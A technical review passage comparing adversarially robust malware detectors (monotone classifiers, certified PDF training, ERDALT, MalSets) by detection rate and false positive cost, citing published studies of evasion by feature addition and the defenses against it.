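The two detectors have the same F1 as Bostani's ordinary network on DREBIN features. If robust training turned the first detector into the second, a table of F1 scores would show no change, even though false alarms had risen fortyfold. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1% could use the first detector as it is, but would have to raise the second one's threshold substantially.

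On the company network with a million benign files and 12,500 malicious ones, the first detector would raise about 560 false alarms and the second about 22,200. Their precision would be 95% and 35%, and their F1 scores would no longer match, at 87% and 51%.

An unchanged F1 does rule some things out. On this test set, a detector with an F1 of 88.9% must satisfy:

malware caught = 0.8 × (1,000 + false alarms)

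Each extra percentage point of FPR adds 90 false alarms, so the detector has to catch 72 more malicious apps, or 7.2% of the malware, to keep the same F1. On Drebin, the FPR of Li's hardened networks rose by two to three percentage points, while their detection rate rose by less than two. Bostani's network can't have followed that pattern, because its F1 would have dropped. It could have raised many more false alarms and also detected much more malware, as in the invented example.

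The same arithmetic limits the FPR. With an F1 of 88.9%, the FPR is between zero and nearly 3%. For the SVM with an F1 of 51% on RAMDA features, it is between zero and about 21%. The SVM would catch only a third of the malware if its FPR were zero, and all of it if its FPR were about 21%.

An operator could not tell from a published FPR of 2% how much malware a detector would catch at an FPR of 0.1%. The organisers of an Android contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) reduce this uncertainty by testing robustness only for detectors that flag at most 1% of benign apps.

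## Monotone detectors: a 13-point loss at a 1% false positive rate

Adversarial training stops some attacks but not others, and studies of it rarely report how much malware a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate. With a monotone detector, adding features to malware provably can't help an attacker. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) reports that, at a false positive rate of about 1%, a monotone detector caught 61.9% of unaltered malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector.

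### Why added features cannot lower the score

For two feature vectors x and x′, x ≤ x′ means that x′ has every feature that x has, and perhaps others. A detector with the score s is monotone if, for every such pair:

x ≤ x′ implies s(x) ≤ s(x′)

A feature-addition attack turns a vector x into some x′ with x ≤ x′. If the detector flagged the original malware, s(x) was above the threshold. Since s(x′) is at least as high, the detector flags the altered version too. The argument holds for any threshold and any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. It doesn't cover malware that the detector originally missed.

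A linear model is monotone if none of its weights is negative. An ordinary neural network is monotone if the same holds in every layer, but constraining only the last layer is not enough. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of an Android malware network, its F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, and an attacker who knew the model could still evade it every time because added features could lower the values that reached the last layer.

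Incer and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. At each branching point, a tree checks whether the program has a certain feature. The training software bounds the outputs below that point so that having the feature never leads to a lower output than lacking it. Because no tree's output can fall when a program gains a feature, their sum can't fall either.

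### Choosing features that attackers can change in only one direction

The 1.1 million Windows files came from VirusTotal, which scanned them between 2011 and 2014. Incer and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and 78% of the files met that threshold. The roughly 200,000 features came from an earlier study. They describe static properties as well as behaviour, such as opening a particular file, because VirusTotal also ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what they do.

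The proof protects a real detector only if attackers can't switch off the features that make a file look malicious. The researchers went through 13 categories of features and considered which changes an attacker could easily make without breaking the malware. They dropped features that were easy to switch both on and off, unless they could rewrite them in a safer form. They kept all or part of eight categories, about 100,000 features in total.

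| Information about the program | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| Imported functions and libraries | Merged imports listed in the file with those loaded at run time, because an attacker can swap one for the other |
| Packers, tools that hide a program's contents | Replaced a feature for each packer with one feature for any packer |
| Number of files opened, written or deleted | Used thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files" |
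| Digital signatures | Reversed them, so that 1 means that a given trusted company did *not* sign the file |
| Network addresses, header metadata, names of the locks that stop malware from infecting a computer twice | Dropped them |

The reversed signatures let a monotone detector use some evidence that a program is benign. A signature from a trusted company can lower a file's score because malware authors can remove one but can't easily obtain one. The researchers trusted only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This caution seems wise because Microsoft reports that criminals impersonate legitimate businesses to obtain valid signing certificates.

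Incer and colleagues reasoned about what attackers could do but did not attack their detector. Work on PDF documents suggests how such reasoning can fail. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes an attack that moves the malicious code to another place in the document, which removes some features and adds others. Combined with deletions, this attack needed at most ten feature changes to get every document tested past a monotone detector.

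### Thirteen points of detection

To imitate real use, Incer and colleagues sorted 5.7 million scans by date and picked five dates. For each date, they trained both detectors on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. They based the training labels on the antivirus results available by that date. The test labels used all scans in the collection, including later ones, because antivirus engines often detect malware only after some time. Both detectors had 1,000 trees and a target FPR of 1%.

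The table gives the detection rate on unaltered malware, with the actual FPR in brackets.

| Date | Ordinary, all features | Monotone, reduced features | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 68.1% (0.92%) | 57.1% (1.02%) | 11 |
| July 2013 | 85.0% (0.81%) | 76.8% (0.78%) | 8 |
| November 2013 | 73.7% (0.91%) | 61.6% (1.10%) | 12 |
| February 2014 | 69.3% (1.05%) | 56.7% (0.99%) | 13 |
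| June 2014 | 76.9% (0.90%) | 57.2% (1.08%) | 20 |
| Average | 74.6% (0.9%) | 61.9% (1.0%) | 13 |

Incer and colleagues call the 13 points the cost of security. Each test had about 20,000 malicious files, so the sampling error in a detection rate is about a third of a point. The loss ranges from 8 to 20 points, which is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test files. At equal FPRs, the loss would probably be slightly larger than 13 points, because the monotone detector had the higher FPR on average.

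On the company network with 12,500 malicious files, the monotone detector would miss about 1,590 more of them than the ordinary one. An operator could recover these 13 points of detection by lowering the monotone detector's threshold. If the scores follow the bell curves used for the earlier estimates, that would raise the FPR from 1% to about 2.5%.

Both detection rates may be somewhat too high, because the collection has about five scans per file and the researchers don't mention removing files from the test sets that were also in the training data. In a separate experiment on 200,000 distinct files, split at random, a monotone detector caught only about 50% of malware at an FPR of 1%. Random splits usually make detection easier, because the training data include software from the same period as the test files. But that detector also had less than a third as much training data, so repeated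 files are only one possible explanation for its lower detection rate.

### The constraint and the missing features

Unlike the ordinary detector, the monotone detector couldn't count added features as signs of harmlessness. It also had only half the features. Incer and colleagues did not train an ordinary detector on the reduced feature set, so their results don't show how much of the loss comes from the monotonicity constraint.

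Gimenez and colleagues tested the two changes separately on their features of Windows files, most of which are numerical. They ran sample attacks on malware and kept the features whose values the attacks never lowered. The table shows the AUC of boosted trees.

| | All features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Monotone | 92.7% | 86.7% |

Dropping features alone caused a loss of 3.7 points, and the constraint alone caused a loss of 4.8. Together they caused a loss of 10.8, more than the sum, probably because a model with fewer features has less other evidence when it can't use signs of harmlessness. The constraint accounts for between 4.8 and 7.1 of the 10.8 points, depending on which change comes first. If the 13-point loss divided in the same way, the constraint would account for roughly six to eight points of it, but the loss at an FPR of 1% may divide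 differently.

The monotone constraint did not reduce evasion when the trees used features that an attacker could lower. With all features, the attacks evaded the monotone trees 26.5% of the time and the ordinary ones 25%. With the selected features, the attacks evaded neither. Selecting features therefore accounts for all the robustness that Gimenez and colleagues measured in these trees. But they tried only eight attacks, with a time limit of 60 seconds each, and ordinary trees offer no guarantee against an attacker who searches longer.

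Herzog and colleagues isolated the effect of the monotone constraint on binary features. They trained ordinary and monotone versions of three models on the same 10,000 Android features, retrained them every month on 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They then repeated the test with an attacker who knew each model and added code from benign apps to all the malware. The monthly retraining also included the altered apps. The table gives F1 scores.

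| Model | Ordinary, unaltered malware | Ordinary, altered malware | Monotone, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 0% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 17.4% | 13.1% |

The constraint lowered the linear model's score by 7 points, the trees' by 14 and the neural network's by 24. None of the five attacks in the study evaded a monotone model. When attackers altered all the malware, the linear model and the trees did better with the constraint. The neural network still did better without it, because monthly retraining enabled the unconstrained version to detect some of the altered apps.

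Both versions had the same features, so the constraint alone can cause large losses like these. The losses are in F1, however, so they could come from any mix of missed malware and false alarms.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports the two errors separately for an ordinary neural network and monotone boosted trees that used the same 3,514 binary features. The network was 99.95% accurate and the best monotone trees were 99.06% accurate. The network flagged 2 of 2,698 benign documents, an FPR of 0.07%, while the trees flagged 48, an FPR of 1.78%. Most of the trees' extra errors were false alarms. Their accuracy was less than one point lower, but their FPR was well above a 1% limit, while the network's was well below it. Some of the difference may come from using trees instead of a network.

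### How the false-positive budget breaks as software changes

Incer and colleagues also measured how far each detector's FPR drifted from its target by testing the detector on the later sets of files without retraining it or changing its threshold. The table gives results for the two detectors trained in March 2013, again with the FPR in brackets.

| Test files from | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
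| March 2013 | 68.1% (0.92%) | 57.1% (1.02%) |
| July 2013 | 71.1% (1.70%) | 61.3% (1.95%) |
| November 2013 | 67.5% (5.71%) | 54.5% (4.62%) |
| February 2014 | 58.0% (9.57%) | 49.4% (9.11%) |
| June 2014 | 46.6% (3.77%) | 44.3% (4.57%) |

Within four months, both FPRs had nearly doubled. By February 2014 they were about nine to ten times as high as at the start. On a network with a million benign files, the monotone detector's false alarms would have risen from 10,200 to 91,100. Aiming for 0.9 times the intended FPR, the safety margin Nguyen and colleagues used, would have made little difference.

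The FPR rose in some periods and fell in others. It was higher on the February 2014 files for every detector trained earlier, including those from November 2013, whose FPRs roughly quadrupled in eleven weeks. Perhaps many new kinds of benign program appeared in that period. Four months later, the FPRs of detectors trained in February 2014 had fallen by about half, but their detection rates had also fallen by 24 points. An operator who leaves a detector unchanged therefore can't tell in advance whether it will raise too many false alarms or miss too much malware.

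Monotonicity made little difference to how the March 2013 detectors aged. Their FPRs stayed within about a point of each other throughout, and by June 2014 the ordinary detector's lead in detection had shrunk from 11 points to 2. But the ordinary and monotone detectors trained in November 2013 and February 2014 were still 11 to 12 points apart in detection that June.

The detectors' age reduced detection more than the monotonicity constraint did. An operator could have brought the FPR back to 1% in February 2014 by raising the threshold, as Berlin recommends for each new release. By the bell-curve estimate, the old ordinary detector would then have caught about 21% of malware and the old monotone one about 16%. Newly trained detectors caught 69% and 57% on the same files. Eleven months without retraining would have lowered detection by 40 points or more, about three times the average loss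 from monotonicity. The exact figures depend on the bell curves, but both detectors had clearly become much worse, with an FPR of 9% and only half the malware detected.

### Two detectors, one budget

Incer and colleagues also built a combined detector, which flags a file if either the ordinary or the monotone detector does. An attacker may get malware past the ordinary detector by adding features, but this can't undo a detection by the monotone one.

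The two parts have to share one false-positive budget, because an alarm from either counts as an alarm:

combined FPR = ordinary FPR + monotone FPR − share of benign files that both flag

If each part used the whole 1% budget, the combined FPR could be from 1% to 2%. To stay within the budget, each part usually needs a stricter setting than it would have alone. The researchers tried 22 pairs of detectors on the files from November 2013. The table shows five of these pairs, with each detection rate followed by the FPR in brackets.

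| Monotone part | Ordinary part | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 37.2% (0.24%) | 71.9% (0.86%) | 72.2% (0.98%) |
| 51.4% (0.42%) | 69.4% (0.79%) | 71.9% (1.00%) |
| 55.9% (0.56%) | 69.4% (0.79%) | 72.9% (1.10%) |
| 55.9% (0.56%) | 65.9% (0.64%) | 70.7% (0.94%) |
| 62.0% (0.92%) | 58.8% (0.34%) | 70.2% (1.10%) |

The researchers highlight the pair in the third row. It caught about 73% of unaltered malware and would still catch 56% of all the malware whatever features an attacker added. Only the ordinary part caught the other 17%, so an attacker might be able to hide those files. On the same files, an ordinary detector alone caught 73.7% at an FPR of 0.91%.

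The two FPRs in that row add up to 1.35%, but both parts flagged the same 0.25% of benign files, so the combined FPR was 1.10%, which exceeds a strict limit of 1%. The pair in the fourth row stays within that limit. It has the same monotone part, so it also protects 56% of the malware, but its overall detection is two points lower.

Within the limit, the pair in the fourth row protects 19 points more malware against additions than the pair in the first row, and catches only 1.5 points less unaltered malware. The loss is small because the two parts detect mostly the same malware. In the third row, the monotone part caught only 3.5 points of malware that the ordinary part had missed.

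An operator who picks the best of 22 pairs from one set of test files should expect a slightly worse result on new files, so a test on all five dates is more convincing. With a monotone part at an FPR of about 0.5%, the combined detector averaged 75.2% detection at an FPR of 1.0%, and the monotone part alone averaged 56.0%. The ordinary detector averaged 74.6%. The combined detector's small lead comes from March 2013, when it did ten points better than the ordinary one. On the other four dates it did between zero and three points worse, with an average loss of just under two points.

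Which detector is best depends on how much of the incoming malware attackers have altered. If altered malware always evades an ordinary detector, the monotone detector catches more than the ordinary one once attackers alter about 17% of the malware. The combined detector would have caught more than the ordinary one if attackers had altered about 3%, even on the four dates when it did no better on unaltered files. Giving the whole budget to the monotone detector raises the share of altered malware caught from 56% to 62%, but this catches more malware overall only when attackers alter more than about 70% of it.

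*Detecting Mimicry Attacks in Windows Malware* (Yin, 2023) describes a later detector of the same kind, whose two parts don't share a false positive budget. It combined an ordinary model with one that was monotone in the 525 features most typical of benign programs. The features describe the order in which a running program calls Windows functions. On unaltered files, the combination raised detection from 98.6% to 99.0% and the FPR from 0.7% to 1.7%. On malware that made extra, harmless calls to imitate benign programs, it raised detection from 72.5% to 96.0%.

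On the company network, that means 10,000 extra false alarms, with 50 more detections if no malware is altered and about 2,900 more detections if all of it is. Yin did not lower the two models' individual FPRs to bring the total back to 0.7%, so the effect on detection at an equal FPR is unknown. Yin chose the number 525 because it gave the best results across the attacks tested, so the benefit would be somewhat smaller against new attacks.

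Removing the 525 features from the second model worked about as well as making them monotone. But when Yin removed more than about 700, the model lost most of its ability to detect malware, because the removed features began to include ones typical of malware. Making the same features monotone caused no similar loss. A developer who isn't sure which features attackers will imitate therefore takes less risk by making too many monotone than by removing too many.

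### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

In late 2018, within months of the work by Incer and colleagues, Microsoft added monotone models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. It credits that work as the inspiration. The models were logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of features into a probability, constrained to exclude clean features. Microsoft later had three monotone models in use against different kinds of attack.

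Microsoft observed the same trade-off as the researchers. Its monotone models detected less malware overall than the unconstrained ones, but they caught some that the others missed because attackers had added clean features. One example is LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers used against industrial companies in 2019. They signed it with valid certificates, which the monotone models ignored. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of the three monotone models blocked malware that no other model blocked. This is good evidence that the model improved detection, but it is hard to judge by how much without the total number of blocks.

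Microsoft gives no FPR for the monotone models and does not explain how it sets their thresholds. The monotone models run alongside the unconstrained ones, and a stacked ensemble, a classifier that takes the models' outputs as its input, makes the final decision. The ensemble can learn to override a monotone model that produces too many false positives. Defender also queries the cloud service mainly about threats it can't identify on the device, so familiar clean programs should seldom reach these models.

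The stacked ensemble may weaken the guarantee, however. In Incer and colleagues' combined detector, an alarm from the monotone part always flags the file. In a stacked ensemble, an attacker can add clean features to lower the unconstrained models' scores, and the final classifier might clear the file even though the monotone score has not fallen. Microsoft does not say whether its ensemble rules this out.

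The models appear to have remained in use. As of July 2025, Microsoft's product documentation still listed "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among those that analyse descriptions of suspicious files in the cloud, and stacked ensembles combined the results. The documentation gives no detection or false positive rates for the monotonic models.

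## Lowering the cost: narrower guarantees and learned features

The monotone detector that Incer and colleagues built withstands any addition, but at an FPR of about 1% it detects 13 percentage points less of the unaltered malware than an ordinary detector. A developer can try to reduce that loss by accepting a narrower guarantee, for example against additions to a single part of a file, or by keeping the full guarantee and describing programs with features that suit a monotone detector better. On PDF documents, a narrower guarantee lowered the FPR from about 2% to 0.6%. On Android apps, a new design raised the F1 of a monotone detector from 24% to 38%, although the same design without the monotonicity constraint reached 48%.

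### Penalising negative weights instead of banning them

In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, Kouzemtchenko (2018), of Google, tried to relax the guarantee. The detector copies the Android network of Grosse and colleagues. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each, uses all 545,333 binary features of the Drebin dataset, and was trained on batches containing 30% malware.

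A network with one output and no negative weights is monotone, so it can't count any feature as a sign that an app is harmless. To recover some of that evidence, Kouzemtchenko also trained networks that could have negative weights but paid for them. The training loss included an extra term:

penalty = λ × (sum of the sizes of all negative weights)

Kouzemtchenko hoped the network would keep a few negative weights where they helped accuracy most, and tried many values of λ as well as a version with squared weights. The best result came from λ = 0.67 with unsquared weights. In the table, evasion is the share of malware that got past the network when an attack added manifest entries.

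| Training | Detection rate | FPR | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.21% | 96.7% |
| No negative weights | 93.7% | 0.75% | 0% |
| Penalty on negative weights | 88.9% | 1.71% | 18.9% |

The relaxed network was worse than the strict one on all three measures. The training procedure must be responsible, not the idea itself. Relaxed training can also produce a network without negative weights, which incurs no penalty, so the best relaxed network must fit the training data at least as well as the best strict one. Training didn't find it. Kouzemtchenko suspected that a small negative weight in one layer could combine with a large positive weight in the next, giving a feature a strong negative influence for a small penalty. But penalising the units' outputs, or the individual products inside each sum, brought no significant improvement.

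The strict network caught the same share of malware as the ordinary one, but its FPR was 3.6 times as high. Kouzemtchenko concludes that full resistance is possible without significant loss of accuracy. On the company network with a million benign files and 12,500 malicious ones, however, false alarms would rise from 2,100 to 7,500 and precision would fall from 85% to 61%. Raising the strict network's threshold to bring its FPR back to 0.21% would cut detection to about 86%, a loss of roughly seven points, according to the bell-curve estimate used for other detectors. Both networks stay within a 1% FPR budget but exceed a 0.1% one. Each row describes a single network, and Kouzemtchenko does not state the number of test apps.

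Another variant seems to have constrained only the manifest features, the only ones the attack could add. No malware evaded it. The paper gives no clean error rates for this variant, so it can't be used to test directly whether a narrower guarantee raises them less.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested the strict constraint on Windows malware detectors and measured a bigger loss. They trained logistic regressions on two million files, using binary features for whether a file contains certain six-byte sequences, and tested them on 80,000 files. Forbidding negative weights reduced detection of unaltered malware from 98.7% to 88.5%. They don't report an FPR, but if about half of the test files were malware, the published precision implies an FPR of roughly 8% both with and without the constraint.

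Fleshman and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade because security vendors would rather miss some malware than raise more false alarms. But missing more malware did not lower the FPR. The constrained model also ranks files less well, with an AUC of 95.5% compared with 99.6% for the ordinary model. However, attackers can't evade it by appending benign byte sequences, whereas appending 41 of them was enough to get every malicious file past the ordinary model.

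The same constraint cut evasion of a neural network that reads raw bytes from 95.4% to 0.6%. The few malicious files that still got through were small. The network had learned to count the padding after the end of a short file as slight evidence of malware, so adding a section, which pushed out some of that padding, lowered the file's score.

### Insertions into one branch of a document

Chen, Wang and colleagues narrowed the guarantee in a more structured way in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. A PDF file is a tree of objects, with separate branches under the root for pages, metadata, actions that run when the file is opened, and other content. The detector uses 3,514 binary features, which belong to 42 branches. Each feature records whether the file has a particular path through the tree, such as /Root/Metadata/Length.

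The researchers measure the size of an attack by the number of branches it changes, however many paths it adds within each one, so adding a thousand pages from a harmless document counts as one change. Even one change leaves the attacker a great deal of freedom. The branch for pages has 1,195 features, which allow up to 2^1195 different vectors, far more than any search could test.

The training covers all of them at once by working with ranges instead of individual vectors:

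1. For a malicious document and one branch, the program lets every 0 in that branch take any value from 0 to 1 and leaves all other features alone.
2. It passes these ranges through the network and computes limits on what each unit, and finally the output, can be.
3. It calculates the loss for the worst output within those limits, adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered document, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

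The same calculation can check a trained network. If the worst output within the limits is still "malware", no insertion into that branch can evade the detector. A worst output of "benign" doesn't prove that an insertion can evade it, because the limits can be wider than the range of outputs that insertions actually produce.

The researchers trained on about 13,000 documents from the Contagio collection and tested on 3,448 malicious and 2,698 benign ones. The table shows errors on unaltered documents, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column is the share of malicious documents for which the calculation proves that insertions within the stated limit can't succeed.

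| Guarantee in training | FPR | False alarms | Malware missed | Accuracy | Proven resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2 | 1 | 99.95% | 0% |
| Insertions into any 1 branch | 0.59% | 16 | 1 | 99.72% | 99.8% |
| Insertions into or deletions from any 1 branch | 0.56% | 15 | 1 | 99.74% | 91.9% |
| Insertions into any 41 branches | 2.30% | 62 | 2 | 98.96% | 99.9% |
| Insertions into all 42 branches | 1.93% | 52 | 1 | 99.14% | 99.2% |

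The harm from robust training is almost entirely in false positives. Every network caught at least 99.9% of the malware, and accuracy fell by at most one point. But the one-branch guarantee multiplied the false positive rate by about eight, and the two widest guarantees multiplied it by about 30.

An operator who can accept an FPR of up to 1% could use the one-branch network but not the 41- or 42-branch ones. The margin is thin, because 16 false alarms among 2,698 documents are compatible with a true FPR from about 0.3% to just under 1%. None of the hardened networks comes close to 0.1%. They might do better at a higher threshold, since they miss so little malware that they could give up some detection, but the researchers report only one operating point for each.

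The one-branch guarantee is also possible with an FPR below 0.59%. Chen and colleagues built an ensemble that deletes each branch of a document in turn and flags the document if the underlying network classifies any of the remainders as malicious. One of those deletions removes anything an attacker inserts into a single branch. The ensemble had seven false alarms, an FPR of 0.26%, and its construction guarantees resistance to one-branch insertions for 99.97% of the malware. So part of the 0.59% comes from the training method, not the guarantee.

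Adversarial training gave even lower FPRs, from 0.07% to 0.15%, but it gave no proof of robustness to insertions for any document. A gradient attack that could insert paths into a single branch evaded the best-protected of these networks about 15% of the time. The researchers cite much worse results from adversarial training elsewhere, including an FPR of 67% for Android apps in the study by Grosse and colleagues. That figure seems to be a mistake, since 67% is an evasion rate in that study.

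### Why a wider guarantee flags more benign documents

The set-inclusion argument explains the pattern. If the guarantee covers all 42 branches, a detector must flag any benign document that contains all the paths of some malicious document it detects. If the guarantee covers only one branch, the detector must flag such a document only when it also matches the malicious one exactly in the other 41 branches, and far fewer benign documents do.

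Suppose a malicious document has one blank page and a script that runs on opening. A harmless order form has the same paths for its page and script, plus metadata and a branch for the form's fields. An attacker who can change every branch could copy the metadata and fields into the malicious document, giving it the same vector as the order form. A detector with the full guarantee therefore has to flag the form. Copying both changes two branches, so a detector with the one-branch guarantee can use the combination of metadata and fields as evidence that the form is harmless.

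Each wider guarantee includes all the narrower ones, so the lowest FPR a detector can reach while catching the same malware never falls as the guarantee widens. The measured FPR fell from 2.30% at 41 branches to 1.93% at 42, but those two guarantees are almost the same, and chance could explain a difference of only ten documents.

The training also penalises failures that could never happen, because it covers insertions that no working document could have, such as the entry that names a script without the entry that makes it run. In addition, the calculated limits overstate how far the output can move. Both make the network flag more documents than the set-inclusion argument requires. The size of this excess is unknown because Chen and colleagues did not count the benign documents that contain all the paths of a malicious one. Their monotone trees, which give the same protection against insertions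 by a different method, had an FPR of 1.78%, close to the 1.93% of the 42-branch network. If both detectors flag mostly the same documents, most of that FPR is probably unavoidable with these features.

The guarantee covers changes to only one branch, so an attacker can insert material into two. Chen and colleagues argue that blocking the easiest attacks still makes evasion more work. They tested this with an attack that mutates real documents and runs each one to check that it is still malicious. The attack got all of its malicious documents past both the ordinary network and the network trained against one-branch insertions and deletions. It needed between 49 and 133 feature changes per document to evade the ordinary network, and between 159 and 475 to evade the robustly trained one. An automated attack can make those changes without much human effort, so the gain is modest.

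An operator who can accept an FPR near 2% has a better option than monotone trees. A network trained against deletions from one branch and insertions into any number of branches had an FPR of 1.89%. It provably resists one-branch deletions for 99% of malicious documents and unlimited insertions for 89%. The monotone trees resist all insertions but have little protection against deletions, so moving the malicious code within a document defeated them every time. A similar attack on the network, combined with scattered insertions and deletions, had still failed on 44% of documents after three weeks.

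These documents are easier to classify than most malware. On the same collection, monotone trees missed about 0.3% of malicious files, whereas Incer and colleagues' monotone detector missed 38% of malicious Windows programs. On harder data, a narrower guarantee might improve detection as well as reduce false alarms, or it might help less with both.

### A monotone detector for every robust one

A developer who needs the full guarantee can still change the features. Gimenez and colleagues give a theoretical reason to try. Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, and let f be a detector that no allowed change to a malicious program can turn from "malicious" to "benign". They prove that there is always a transformation g of the features and a monotone detector m such that:

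f(φ(P)) = m(g(φ(P)))

For example, the robust detector's own verdict can serve as the new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No attack can lower that feature, because the detector is robust, and a detector that repeats it is monotone.

So with the right features, a developer gives up nothing by using a monotone model. But the result doesn't provide a way to find those features, and the easy construction requires already having a robust detector. The set-inclusion bound also still applies, because the transformation can only use information in the original features.

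### Learning features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues' method, ERDALT, learns the transformation from examples. They run attack tools on malware and subtract each file's original features from its altered ones. For example, an attack that replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. A monotone detector can't safely use the first count, because the attacker can lower it, but it can use the sum of the two, which stays the same.

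ERDALT finds such sums automatically. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the original features, and a monotone network turns these into a score. The developer trains both parts together to classify files, and adds a penalty whenever the first layer gives a negative output for one of the recorded changes. If δ₁ to δₙ are the changes that an attacker makes one after another, and L is the first layer, then:

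L(altered features) − L(original features) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ)

If none of the terms on the right is negative, the attack can't lower any input to the monotone network, so it can't lower the score. This proves robustness only if the training covers every change attackers can make and removes every negative output. The researchers trained on 1,033 altered files, so they call the detector empirically robust rather than certified.

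The method helps less against plain feature addition. If an attacker can add any single binary feature, L must not be negative for any of those additions, so none of the layer's weights can be negative and ERDALT becomes an ordinary monotone network. It can improve on that only when attackers swap features, as in the CreateFile example, or when their tools always change several features together.

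The training set had 12,000 benign files and 12,000 malicious ones from 120 malware families. The test set had 4,611 benign files and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 other families. Most of the features are numerical, not binary. In the table, resistance is the share of malware samples that the detector caught under all eight attacks.

| Detector | AUC | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
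| Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| First layer with an ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees with adversarial training | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Random forest on selected features | 95.2% | 100% |

The learned layer more than made up for the performance lost to the monotone constraint. ERDALT's AUC was 5.6 points higher than the plain monotone network's and slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It was also far higher than the 69.0% AUC of a monotone network with 40 features that the researchers had picked by hand as hard for attackers to change.

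But the ordinary network is a weak baseline. ERDALT's AUC is 4.5 points below that of ordinary boosted trees. With adversarial training, those trees resisted attacks about as well as ERDALT and lost no AUC. A random forest restricted to features whose values the recorded attacks never lowered was more accurate than ERDALT, and no attack evaded it.

Gimenez and colleagues report neither an FPR nor a detection rate for ERDALT, so an operator can't tell from these results how many false alarms it would raise or how much malware it would miss in practice. Their test set was large enough to estimate the detection rate at an FPR of 1%, which allows 46 false alarms.

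### Scoring an app by its strongest evidence

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues introduce in *More Is Never Less*, gives a full guarantee against additions and has no fixed list of features. Most Android detectors use only a list of features chosen during training. In the researchers' data, 85% of the distinct feature names in the test period never occurred in the training year, so a detector with a fixed list can't use them.

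MalSets scores an app in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns the name of each feature, such as a permission to send text messages, into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Similar names tend to get similar numbers, so the detector can make some use of names it has never seen.
2. A small trained network turns each embedding into 200 numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number over all the app's features.
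4. A final layer adds up the 200 maximums, with weights that can't be negative.

If S is the set of features in the app and φⱼ(s) is the number that feature s gets in position j, the score is:

score(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ × max {φⱼ(s) : s in S}, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

The small network processes each feature separately, so adding a feature doesn't change the outputs for the features already present. The new feature can only raise each maximum or leave it unchanged. Since the weights aren't negative, the score can't fall, no matter how many features the attacker adds or how much the attacker knows about the model. The small network itself needs no constraint, so it can learn any function of an embedding that suits the data.

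Taking the maximum also keeps large apps from looking suspicious merely because of their size. In an ordinary monotone detector, many slightly suspicious features can add up to a high score, and the constraint prevents any feature from lowering it. The apps in this study had a median of 199 features, but one had 36,265. Replacing the maximum with a sum while keeping the final layer monotone lowered F1 from 38.4% to 36.3%.

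### How much of the loss remains

Herzog and colleagues trained every detector on apps from 2021 and retrained it monthly, as in the earlier comparison of ordinary and monotone models. The next table gives F1 for July 2022 to December 2024. The last column gives F1 when an attacker who knows the model alters all the malware and the altered apps can enter the monthly retraining data.

| Detector | Unaltered malware | Altered malware |
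|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 17.4% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Monotone linear model | 23.6% | 23.6% |

MalSets is much better than the earlier monotone detectors and about as good on unaltered malware as several ordinary ones. Its 0.9-point lead over DeepDrebin is within the variation between training runs. The researchers' claim that it keeps the robustness of monotone detectors while achieving state-of-the-art performance is true among detectors that fully resist additions. On unaltered malware, however, DRMD scores five points higher and the unconstrained version of MalSets almost ten.

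That last gap is the loss due to the guarantee. The researchers report it as 20% in relative terms, compared with 23% for the linear model, 37% for boosted trees and 65% for a neural network. However, the linear model lost only 7 percentage points, fewer than MalSets. A version of MalSets limited to a list of 10,000 features also had a smaller relative loss than the full version, at 18%. The new design therefore loses hardly less to monotonicity than the alternatives with the smallest losses, but it starts from a much better detector, so it still performs better after the loss.

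The text embeddings may not be the main reason. A monotone detector that also took maximums, but used a plain list of 100,000 binary features instead of embeddings, reached an F1 of 40.5%, two points above MalSets. F1 was 38.6% with embeddings of the same 100,000 features. A longer list also raised the F1 of monotone boosted trees from 23.9% to 28.2%, though the linear model got worse. These gains fit the earlier finding that fewer malware samples have all their features inside some benign app when the list is longer. List length may also help explain why Kouzemtchenko's strict network, which used all 545,333 features, lost so little.

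Part of the improvement came from the training settings. When Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets with the settings they had chosen for DeepDrebin, its F1 in the months they used for tuning fell from 76.9% to 65.8%. One difference is that MalSets weights errors on malware more heavily during training because malware is rare. This encourages a detector to flag more apps, so MalSets and DeepDrebin may well operate at different FPRs.

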